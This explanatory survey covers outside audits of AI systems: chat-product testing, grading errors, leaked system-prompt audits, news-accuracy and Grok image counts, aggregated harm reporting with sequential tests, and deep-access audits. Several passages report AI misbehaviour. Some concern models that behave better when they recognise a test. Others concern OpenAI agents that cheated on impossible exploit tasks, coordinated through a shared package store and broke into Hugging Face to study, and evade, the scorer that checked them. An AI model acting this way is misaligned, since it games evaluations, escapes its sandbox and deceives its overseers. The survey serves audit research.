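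On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the programming interface than in the chat product. Some gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 28.4 points worse on the sycophancy test in the chat product. Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the programming interface barely changed the average size of the gap, which went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The researchers could not confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models.

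Results from the programming interface and the chat app don't always differ in the same direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations in which another AI played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as in ChatGPT, but GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires and found their answers less hostile through the programming interface. Researchers therefore can't use a standard correction to convert one kind of result into the other.

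Matching a model's settings to those in the chat product helps make their answers more alike, but doesn't remove every difference. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health answers, matched the reasoning and web search settings of GPT-5.4 to those in ChatGPT. ChatGPT still displayed a short preamble before each answer that GPT-5.4 did not produce when used outside ChatGPT.

The pharmacist should therefore test the chat product if the complaint is about the chat product. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies, and at that pace 5,000 responses would take 100 hours. Someone who doesn't have that much time can still use the programming interface, provided they draw conclusions only about what they tested.

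### Grading the answers

Graders should not know which product or prompt version produced an answer. In the pharmacist's test, a colleague could remove the words "nurse" and "cleaner" and any distinctive formatting, then shuffle the replies. Two people should then separately grade at least a sample of the replies, using written rules with examples.

Even careful people disagree about subtle behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade every reply for behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions. The correlation between their scores was only 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for broad measures of good and bad behaviour. When agreement is this low, it is useful to check whether the results depend on the grader. In this study, the main results held with either grader's scores.

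AI graders make large samples affordable, and they work well on simple tasks. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,280 answers by hand and agreed with their automated scoring 98.7 per cent of the time, but most of that scoring involved finding a multiple-choice letter or a number. In the delusion study, GPT-5 agreed with each human grader more than the humans agreed with each other. This suggests the grading was consistent, but all three graders could still have made the same mistakes.

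Small grading errors can change a result. Suppose an AI grader catches 90 per cent of missed warnings but wrongly flags 5 per cent of good answers. A true failure rate of 10 per cent would appear as 13.5 per cent. The pharmacist can correct for this by measuring both error rates on a hand-graded sample and calculating (13.5 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), which gives 10 per cent. The correction fails if the grader makes more mistakes on replies to cleaners than on replies to nurses, so the hand-graded sample has to include plenty of both.

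### Silent updates and models that notice a test

Kirgis and colleagues tested a model under the same name in the programming interface two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. The name did not indicate the change. Some names, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", identify a fixed version, while others, such as "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", refer to whatever version the company currently serves. Researchers should use a dated version where one exists.

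The record should give the subscription level, along with the model name, dates, settings and transcripts that any report needs. It should also include refusals and technical errors, because leaving them out can change the failure rate. Testers should not keep sexual images that appear to show children, because possessing them is a crime in most countries, even for researchers.

The design of a test can limit the damage from an update halfway through. The pharmacist should send both versions of a pair at nearly the same time, so that an update affects both groups. Repeating a small fixed set of prompts at the start, middle and end would help reveal a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds a *null test*, which checks the method for faults by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, where it should find no difference.

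Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. Some models' written reasoning has included comments that a prompt looks like an evaluation, and if a model behaves better when a prompt seems to be a test, the audit will be too favourable. Outsiders often can't see that reasoning, but they can avoid exam-like wording, use questions from real people, and run some prompts in both a natural and an obviously artificial form. Different behaviour on the two forms would be a warning sign, but similar behaviour is only weak reassurance because the model may have recognised both as tests.

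### Auditing the hidden instructions

Companies that build applications on someone else's model write hidden system prompts for it, but users have extracted and published many of these. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) devised a method for auditing these prompts and applied it to 88 commercial products, including chatbots, coding assistants and search tools.

The auditor first divides a system prompt into short passages, usually single sentences, and sets aside those that the product needs in order to work. For example, an instruction to save users' preferences with a particular tool is outside the audit, but an added clause against saving sensitive information is inside it. The auditor then labels each remaining passage as protective or problematic for users. The labels cover eight subjects:

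- whether the product admits to being an AI
- truthfulness
- privacy
- safe use of tools
- users' control and freedom from manipulation
- responses to unsafe requests
- prevention of harm
- fairness

Labeling takes three rounds. First, an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, proposes labels, including doubtful ones, to miss as little as possible. Trained annotators then reject proposals that the text doesn't support and add anything the model missed. Finally, three experts decide the final labels. They call a passage problematic only if all three agree, because a false accusation could damage a company's reputation.

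The audit produced 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones (the total in the abstract is larger, at 3,249 instructions). All but one of the 88 products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 covered all eight subjects. Thirty-four had at least one problematic instruction. One prompt included an instruction never to say the model was an AI. The experts set aside 29 passages as borderline, including an instruction never to suggest ending the conversation.

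Leaked prompts may be incomplete or out of date. Lin and colleagues looked for a second copy of each prompt in other public collections and found one for 50 products, but the two copies overlapped by more than 70 per cent for only 22 of them. They attribute the low overlaps mainly to collections having different versions and copying different amounts of the prompt. The sample also probably lacks products with well-guarded prompts.

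The ranking of companies deserves more caution than the individual findings. Anthropic came first, with an average of 62.3 protective labels per product, but a long prompt can collect many labels through repetition, and a well-trained model may need fewer instructions. Anthropic's own model also made the first selection of passages. The human reviewers may have corrected any resulting bias, and repeating that selection with another company's model would be an easy way to check.

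A product also may not follow its instructions, so outside testers can best use them as a source of hypotheses. One of the prompts contained instructions to "never discuss sensitive, personal, or emotional topics" and to offer no support to users who persisted. A researcher could send that product paired messages, with and without signs of distress, and count how often it refuses to help.

### News answers from four AI assistants

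In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published one of the year's largest outside audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Between 24 May and 10 June, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and the organisers did not choose them for difficulty.

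Each question went into a new chat. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They graded each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. A "significant" problem was one with a material effect, such as an error that could mislead a reader.

They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy problems at 20 per cent. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, against 37 per cent for Copilot, 36 per cent for ChatGPT and 30 per cent for Perplexity. With about 675 answers from each assistant, the gap between Gemini and the others is far too large to be chance, but the one-point difference between Copilot and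 ChatGPT could easily be.

The design's strengths include its ordinary questions and blind grading. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a different test, in which NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard built 30 questions around known propaganda. Six chatbots handled those questions better than four search engines did. Both audits can be right, because resisting a known falsehood is a different task from summarising today's news with proper sources.

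The 45 per cent figure still needs careful interpretation. The broadcasters asked the assistants to use their own journalism where possible, which most users don't do, and they lifted technical blocks that normally kept the assistants from reaching some of it. They also have a commercial and political interest in the result, since assistants compete with them for readers. Project teams rechecked every significant problem the graders reported, which should have removed some false alarms, but the study had no comparison group of articles written by people. And the 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions, so they are better evidence about those stories than about news in general. The rate of significant problems other than sourcing ranged from 9 per cent for a question about the 2026 World Cup to 48 per cent for one about Donald Trump's trade war.

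The results also dated quickly. OpenAI had replaced the default model in ChatGPT before EBU published them in October 2025. The results are still good evidence of how four assistants handled the news in mid-2025, and a useful baseline for anyone who repeats the test.

### Counting Grok's sexualised images

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly, so three outside groups were able to count them without sending any prompts.

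*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported counts by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reported the third count, which Bouchaud carried out for the research group AI Forensics, with a Google model as grader and a manual check of 100 images.

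| Count | Images examined | Dates | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, in Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January 2026 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics, in Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |

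The groups reported different shares because they were counting different things. In the AI Forensics sample, 81 per cent of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, so about 43 per cent of all the images showed women dressed that way. That is close to the newspaper's 41 per cent, although the dates barely overlap and the definitions aren't identical. The Center used a broad definition that included swimwear, sexual positions and fluids meant to look sexual.

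With samples this large, the definition affects the result far more than chance does. The sampling error on the Center's 65 per cent is less than one percentage point either way. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images were sexualised, a share the Center applied to an estimated total of 4.6 million images to reach its headline figure of about 3 million. The newspaper estimated at least 1.8 million from a total of 4.4 million over a slightly shorter period.

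The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated more than 23,000 overall. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture would add to the uncertainty. None of the three definitions depends on consent, so the totals may include some pictures that people asked Grok to make of themselves. Even so, the lowest count is well over a million images in nine days, and no plausible correction would make the problem small.

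The timing of the collection also mattered. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, only 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X by 15 January, so a researcher who started scraping that day would have found far fewer of them.

X restricted the feature during January, and AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the rate on X had fallen below 10 per cent by the middle of the month. But people could still make far more explicit pictures on Grok's own website and app than on X, including full nudity. An auditor who checked only the public posts would have seen a large improvement and missed the private images.

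## Combining many reports into evidence

People who use an AI system see things that outside testers can't, such as images made in a private app. But one person's complaint can't show whether the system has a fault or the person was unlucky, so aggregated individual reporting pools reports from many people. Dai and colleagues proposed it in 2025 and revised the proposal in 2026. They know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI, so most of the evidence on such schemes comes from vaccines, online video and ride-hailing.

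Before collecting any reports, the organiser has to settle which system the reports are about (the *evaluated system*), who may report (the *affected population*), who will collect and analyse the reports (the *administrator*), and what the administrator will do if the analysis gives a certain result. Dai and colleagues offer several examples, including these:

| Evaluated system | Affected population | Administrator | Result that triggers action | Action |
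|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines in use in the US | Everyone who received one | Two government health agencies | A side effect appears unusually often | Further studies and a public notice |
| An AI tool that writes up medical appointments | Clinicians who use it | The hospital system that bought it | A recurring error that could harm patients | Feedback to the developer and guidance for clinicians |
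| A bank's loan algorithm (hypothetical) | Everyone who applied for a loan | A non-profit | One group suffers unjustified refusals more often | Evidence for a discrimination case |

The reports must all concern the same system. Public AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about any AI product, so counting their entries is a poor way to learn how one chatbot behaves. The people affected need not all be users, though, and may include users' relatives or patients.

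Who runs a reporting system limits how it can respond to reports. A developer can quickly withdraw a faulty version, but it can also withhold embarrassing results. A non-profit can't change the product and may run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped drivers find errors in their pay, no longer exists.

### Looking for patterns or forwarding complaints

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports from anyone about health problems after a vaccination. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run it and search the reports for unusual patterns. According to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, the agencies use VAERS to detect rare side effects, find out which patients are at risk and spot mistakes in how staff give vaccines. A report does not show that the vaccine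 caused the illness, because some people would have fallen ill anyway. FDA therefore treats a suspicious pattern as a reason for further study in systems with better data.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank or lender to the company concerned, which must respond. This helps the person who complained, but a bank could settle a thousand complaints about the same unfair fee one by one and go on charging it. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from patterns in this database, though they don't claim to have searched thoroughly. Academics have found troubling trends by analysing the complaints together, so the data could support more than the bureau's procedure uses them for. A developer's complaint form could serve both purposes if someone answered each complaint and someone else counted similar ones to find patterns.

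### Regretted videos and drivers' pay

In 2019, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published 28 people's stories about where YouTube's recommendations had led them. It then built the RegretsReporter extension, which let people report videos. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people took part between July 2020 and May 2021, and 1,662 of them reported 3,362 videos.

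The extension also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones, so Mozilla could calculate rates. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos YouTube had recommended to them, against 9.6 of every 10,000 they had found by searching. On its own, the finding that 71 per cent of reported videos came from recommendations would have proved little, because a YouTube executive had said that recommendations drove at least 70 per cent of viewing time.

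The rate was also higher in countries where English is not the main language, at 17.5 per 10,000 against 11.0. YouTube may serve those countries worse, but the same gap would appear if volunteers there were about 60 per cent more likely to report the same video. Mozilla accepts that cultural differences in reporting could explain the gap. It also deliberately left "regret" undefined. Research assistants who reviewed a third of the reports estimated that about 12 per cent of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended. YouTube responded publicly, but according to Dai and colleagues it never said whether the study led to any change.

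*FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for collecting ride-hailing pay data that the researchers designed with a Colorado union. The union's organisers thought a 2023 transparency bill had failed partly because company lobbyists could cite internal data and the organisers could not. The researchers first suggested a code in the car that passengers would scan to enter what they had paid, but drivers objected that a passenger's complaint could get them barred from the app. In the final version, drivers link their Uber accounts, and the tool copies their records of past rides, including passengers' fares, through a company that supplies payroll data.

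Forty-five drivers shared data on 76,625 rides, and Uber kept an average of 30 per cent of the fare. This average is a little high because the researchers left out rides on which Uber lost money. Drivers who answered a survey thought 21 per cent would be fair and guessed that Uber kept 55 per cent, but the true figure for their rides was 33 per cent. The data supported the drivers' complaint but also showed that they overestimated Uber's share. Unlike a complaint form, FairFare copies good rides as well as bad ones, so the main remaining bias is in who signs up.

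In June 2024 Colorado's governor signed a law that requires companies to show both the fare and the driver's share after each ride. Dai and colleagues credit FairFare with direct legislative impact, but Calacci and colleagues are more cautious about their own work. They can't trace any wording in the law to their data, and their evidence of influence is an interview with two union officials who hoped to keep working with them. The officials felt better prepared for negotiations, but extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept 80 per cent or more, often persuaded people more than averages did.

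### From a share of reports to a risk of harm

Most reporting schemes do not record what everyone does, so the administrator has to work from the reports alone. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows what such reports can prove about whether a system harms one group more than others. Its method compares the group's share of reports with its share of users.

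Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 are over 65. The administrator receives 200 reports of dangerous medical advice, 35 of them from the over-65s. This group makes up 10 per cent of users but 17.5 per cent of reports, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

Older users might get worse advice, or they might simply complain more. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the *report-to-incidence ratio*, which is the rate of reports divided by the rate of actual harm. A group's ratio rises if its members report more of the harm they suffer, and also if they send more mistaken reports. The argument then takes three steps:

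1. By Bayes' rule, the over-representation equals the group's reporting rate divided by everyone's reporting rate. Here that is 3.5 per cent ÷ 2 per cent = 1.75.
2. Each reporting rate is a rate of harm multiplied by a report-to-incidence ratio. The 1.75 is therefore the group's *relative risk* (its rate of harm divided by everyone's) multiplied by its report-to-incidence ratio divided by everyone's.
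3. If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most *b* times everyone's, and its over-representation is at least β (beta), its relative risk must be at least β ÷ *b*.

With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4, so users over 65 suffer this harm at least 40 per cent more often than the average user.

Administrators can't determine *b* from the reports, so they have to use other evidence or assume a value. If older users send 1.75 times as many reports for the same amount of harm, the bound falls to 1 and the reports no longer support the finding. Administrators should publish this threshold so that readers can judge whether such a difference in reporting is plausible.

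### A test that can run after every report

With only 35 reports from the group, part of the over-representation could be due to chance. The administrator also wants to raise the alarm as early as possible, which means checking again whenever a report arrives. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Someone who reran an ordinary 5 per cent test after every report would eventually get a false alarm if the reports kept coming.

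Dai and colleagues solve this with a *sequential test*, which allows repeated checking. The version they favour works like a series of bets. For example, an administrator might monitor 20 groups and accept a 5 per cent chance of ever accusing the system wrongly. If one group makes up 10 per cent of users and β is 1.5, the administrator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that this group sends no more than 15 per cent of reports (1.5 × 10 per cent).

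1. Before the next report arrives, the administrator chooses a bet between 0 and 1, using only earlier reports.
2. If the report comes from the group, the money is multiplied by 1 + bet × 0.85. If it comes from anyone else, the money is multiplied by 1 − bet × 0.15.
3. The administrator raises the alarm if the money reaches $400, which is the number of groups divided by the error level (20 ÷ 0.05).

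Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying. With the bet fixed at 1, a report from the group adds ln(1.85) = 0.615 to the score, and any other report subtracts 0.163. The alarm threshold is ln(400), or about 5.99.

The administrator can check after every report because the game is never favourable when the claim is true. If the group sends exactly 15 per cent of reports, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, so the administrator breaks even on average. If the group sends fewer, the administrator loses on average. By Ville's inequality, a player who starts such a game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 400 chance of *ever* reaching $400. Across 20 groups, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 20 ÷ 400, or 5 per cent.

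A real alarm comes sooner when the group sends a larger share of the reports. If the group sends 40 per cent of them, the score rises by an average of 0.4 × 0.615 − 0.6 × 0.163 = 0.148 per report and reaches the threshold after about 40 reports. At 30 per cent, it takes about 85 reports.

At 20 per cent, a bet of 1 fails. The group is still over the 15 per cent limit, but the frequent small losses outweigh the gains and the score drifts down. The best bet in that case is smaller:

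(0.20 − 0.15) ÷ (0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.39

With that bet the score rises by only 0.009 per report, so the alarm takes about 660 reports. Since the administrator doesn't know the true share in advance, the test adjusts the bet as reports arrive. The bet starts at 0. A first report from the group would raise it to 1, and a report from someone else would then lower it to about 0.78. The adjustments shrink as evidence accumulates. Learning the bet this way requires some extra reports, but it keeps the test from getting stuck on a losing bet.

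### Young men and myocarditis

Some Covid-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. Dai and colleagues replayed VAERS's myocarditis reports from 2021 in the original order to see how soon their method could have shown the risk. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, accepted a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm and set β at 2.

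They compared the betting test with two versions of a *z-test*, which raises an alarm when a group's count of reports goes too far above the expected number. The approximate version is faster, but its guarantee holds only for large numbers of reports, so they didn't let it raise an alarm before the 25th report.

| Test | Reports before it flagged men aged 18–29 | Reports before it flagged boys aged 12–17 |
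|---|---|---|
| Approximate z-test | 34 (22 February) | 256 (10 May) |
| Betting test | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |
| Exact z-test | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |

The pattern appeared later among boys in every test, partly because the US did not authorise vaccination for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. In real life, doctors first noticed individual cases, and researchers then confirmed the pattern among young men by analysing the reports.

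Dai and colleagues already knew which illness to look for when they ran the replay. An administrator who watched 1,000 symptoms in all 29 groups would need a threshold a little more than twice as high, ln(290,000) ≈ 12.6 instead of ln(290) ≈ 5.7. A more serious limit is that young men get myocarditis more often than other people even without a vaccine. The alarm would have been a good reason to investigate them first, but showing that the vaccine was responsible would still have required a comparison with unvaccinated young men.

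### Mortgage refusals

The second trial used US mortgage data from 2019, in which journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No applicants had filed reports, so Dai and colleagues simulated reports using about 183,000 refused applicants at three large lenders and 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The table shows how many reports the betting test needed on average before its first alarm, with the true relative risk of the flagged group in brackets.

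| β | Applicants with healthier finances report more | Every refused applicant reports | Applicants with weaker finances report more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The test found groups that did suffer more, even in the last column, where most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm. Some groups there had a report-to-incidence ratio 2.7 times the average, far too high for the bound to guarantee anything. Alarms also came soonest in that column, so a quick alarm isn't a sign of severe harm.

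The approximate z-test needed only 60 to 85 reports at β = 1.2. But at β = 1.6, when weaker applicants reported more, the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The exact z-test was slower than the betting test throughout. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low β and raising it after an alarm, which their method allows without increasing the risk of error. Conditions in the simulation were more favorable than in real life in one respect, because only people who had actually been refused a loan could report.

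### Where the assumptions can fail

Outsiders often don't know each group's share of users. Even for vaccines, Dai and colleagues had figures by age and by sex but not for the two combined, so they estimated the share of young men by multiplying the share who were young by the share who were male. Any error in a group's estimated share also distorts its over-representation. If the over-65s in the earlier example were really 15 per cent of users, their over-representation would fall from 1.75 to 1.17. A cautious administrator would use the highest plausible share from surveys.

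Auditors can also compare reports across products. Vaccine researchers check whether a side effect makes up a larger share of one vaccine's reports than of other vaccines' reports. *Post-marketing safety profile of meningococcal group B vaccines* uses this method, but cautions that different vaccines go to people of different ages with different risks. The users of two chatbots may also differ in age and risk.

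Groups can also be batches of a medicine or versions of a model, and a developer can count the users of each version exactly. Comparing versions would help detect a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which seemed to affect everyone. A test that compared only age groups or sexes would miss it, because no group would send more than its share of reports.

Unequal willingness to report is harder to deal with. People report less if they don't know the form exists, can't read its language or fear the consequences. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, which covers 21 years of VAERS data, notes that public attention increases reporting. If the increase were equal across groups, each group's share of reports would stay the same, but a news story about heart problems in young men will mostly prompt reports from young men and their doctors. Reports from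 before the publicity are therefore better evidence than those from after it.

Payment could have a similar effect. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a US plan to reimburse doctors who report suspected side effects. Comparing report counts from before and after such a change would be misleading, and each group's share of reports would also shift if some groups see doctors more often. An administrator can estimate these differences in reporting by asking a random sample of users whether they suffered the harm and whether they reported it.

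Organised false reports are especially dangerous for a test that reacts to small numbers of reports. HHS, the US health department, acknowledges that some VAERS reports are false because anyone can submit one. In the 20-group example, with the bet fixed at 1, ten false reports in a row from one group would raise the score from zero to 6.15 and set off the alarm. False reports can also hide a harm. If a group sends 40 per cent of genuine reports, and someone doubles the total with invented complaints from people outside the group, the group's share drops to 20 per cent. The wait for an alarm then grows from about 40 reports to 660 or more.

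Ville's inequality offers no protection against a reporting campaign, since it assumes a stable pattern of reporting. Administrators can limit how many reports each person files, merge duplicates and check a random sample before acting on an alarm. Mozilla excluded two volunteers who had filed 231 and 109 reports, when nobody else had filed more than 65. Requiring proof that the reporter used the system would stop more abuse, but it would deter people who need to stay anonymous.

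Some harms produce too few reports to test. If a group is over-represented in the reports by a factor of three, the betting test needs about 85 reports to detect this when the group is 10 per cent of users, and about 1,000 when it is 1 per cent. Harms to the smallest groups therefore take longest to detect, and the lack of an alarm is not evidence that these groups are safe. Serious harms are a little easier to detect, because people are more likely to report serious events than minor ones, as *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination* points out.

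Some harms are never reported, because the person is ashamed or doesn't feel harmed. The people who wrote to Sam Altman in March 2025 to say that ChatGPT understood them probably wouldn't have filled in a complaint form. Their relatives might have, which is a good reason to accept reports from relatives too. Public posts can also give clues. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, where posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The posts can't show how common such use was, or whether the model caused the growth. A developer can look further, because it holds the conversations that nobody complained about. Anthropic's Clio, for example, groups transcripts from its chatbot Claude into clusters to reveal unexpected uses. Outsiders can't do the same because they don't have the transcripts.

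## Audits that need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access

Only the developer holds transcripts and many other kinds of information. A tester with an ordinary account can count how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter that the company could switch off at any time. The tester also can't find out what was in the training data, or whether managers followed the company's own rules before a release.

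Some models are never released to the public. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task.) According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Testing ChatGPT would not have revealed what that model was doing.

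### What each level of access adds

Auditors call partial access to a model's internals *grey-box access* and full access *white-box access*. Full access includes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An audit of a company also needs documents and interviews, because a model's internals can't show why someone approved its release.

| Access | What an auditor can check | What the auditor can still miss |
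|---|---|---|
| The model with its safety filters switched off | How much of the product's safety depends on the filters | Whether the public version has the same filters and settings |
| The raw *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers | Whether the model recognised a test or planned to break a rule | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Weights, and permission to retrain the model | Dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out | Risks from the company's other models |
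| Logs of training, testing and computer use | Whether the company ran the tests it reported, and whether it trained models it didn't mention | Anything missing from the logs |
| Risk assessments, release checklists and records of decisions | Whether the company followed its own rules on paper | Doubts and pressure that nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice | What staff don't know or are afraid to say |

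Most outside testers still have only the access any customer has. The main exception is METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), this access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR also concluded that checking a whole company at intervals is more promising than checking one model when it goes on sale.

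Reading a company's documents is cheaper, but the auditor then depends more on the company's account. When METR (2025) reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, it found the evidence clear and reasonably complete. A review like this can expose weak reasoning but is less likely to expose a false premise.

### The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal

A January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues gives the fullest plan for audits with deep access. It covers developers whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best. Several of its writers work for organisations that already do this kind of assessment, including METR, so they stand to gain from demand for it.

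Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each, they would verify the company's claims, then compare its practice with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The comparison with best practice matters because a company can fully comply with its own policy even when that policy is weak.

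Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit can be accurate about one model and still give people a false impression of the developer. The auditor may have seen the safest model while the company uses a riskier one internally. The company may change a filter or add a tool the week after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for example when a chatbot that refuses harmful requests becomes part of an agent that splits a task into harmless-looking steps. Safeguards on a public product do little if a thief can copy the weights and run the model without them.

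The paper defines four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which tell readers how much an audit's conclusion is worth. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice |
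| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Carelessness, and test results chosen to look good | Long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | All models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
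| AAL-4 | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When it was published, only AAL-1 had been tried, and the paper gives METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as an example. So even in the best audits of 2025, auditors accepted most of what the company told them without verifying it. The two highest levels still need technical research, and Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-4 might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

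An audit's conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed. The report would list what the auditor had left out and why. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal. The public might see only a redacted version, but the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report.

The rules on independence mostly come from financial auditing. A lead auditor could hold no shares in the company, and anyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. Auditors would have to wait a set period before moving to or from a company they audit. Payment could not depend on the audit's result, and no single client should supply more than a set share of an auditor's income. Other professions often set that limit at 10 or 15 per cent, but Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher one because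 there are few frontier developers to work for.

They accept that these rules don't remove the main problem, which is that an auditor whose fee is fixed may still go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again. They would therefore require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3, and they wanted progress towards such arrangements at all levels by the end of 2026.

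The paper also proposes safe harbors for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established practice and nobody escapes liability for harm as a result. Companies would get more modest protection. They could correct factual errors in a draft and fix faults before the results came out, which would give them a reason to let auditors find them.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

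The break-in at Hugging Face led to the most detailed outside investigation so far of an AI company's internal models. The investigators describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can break into software. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. But in an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, this was impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

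#### What the investigators saw and found

The team spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. It received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. It also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit the calculated flags, because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks. An investigator with only Hugging Face's server records could have documented the attack,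 but would probably have guessed wrongly that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

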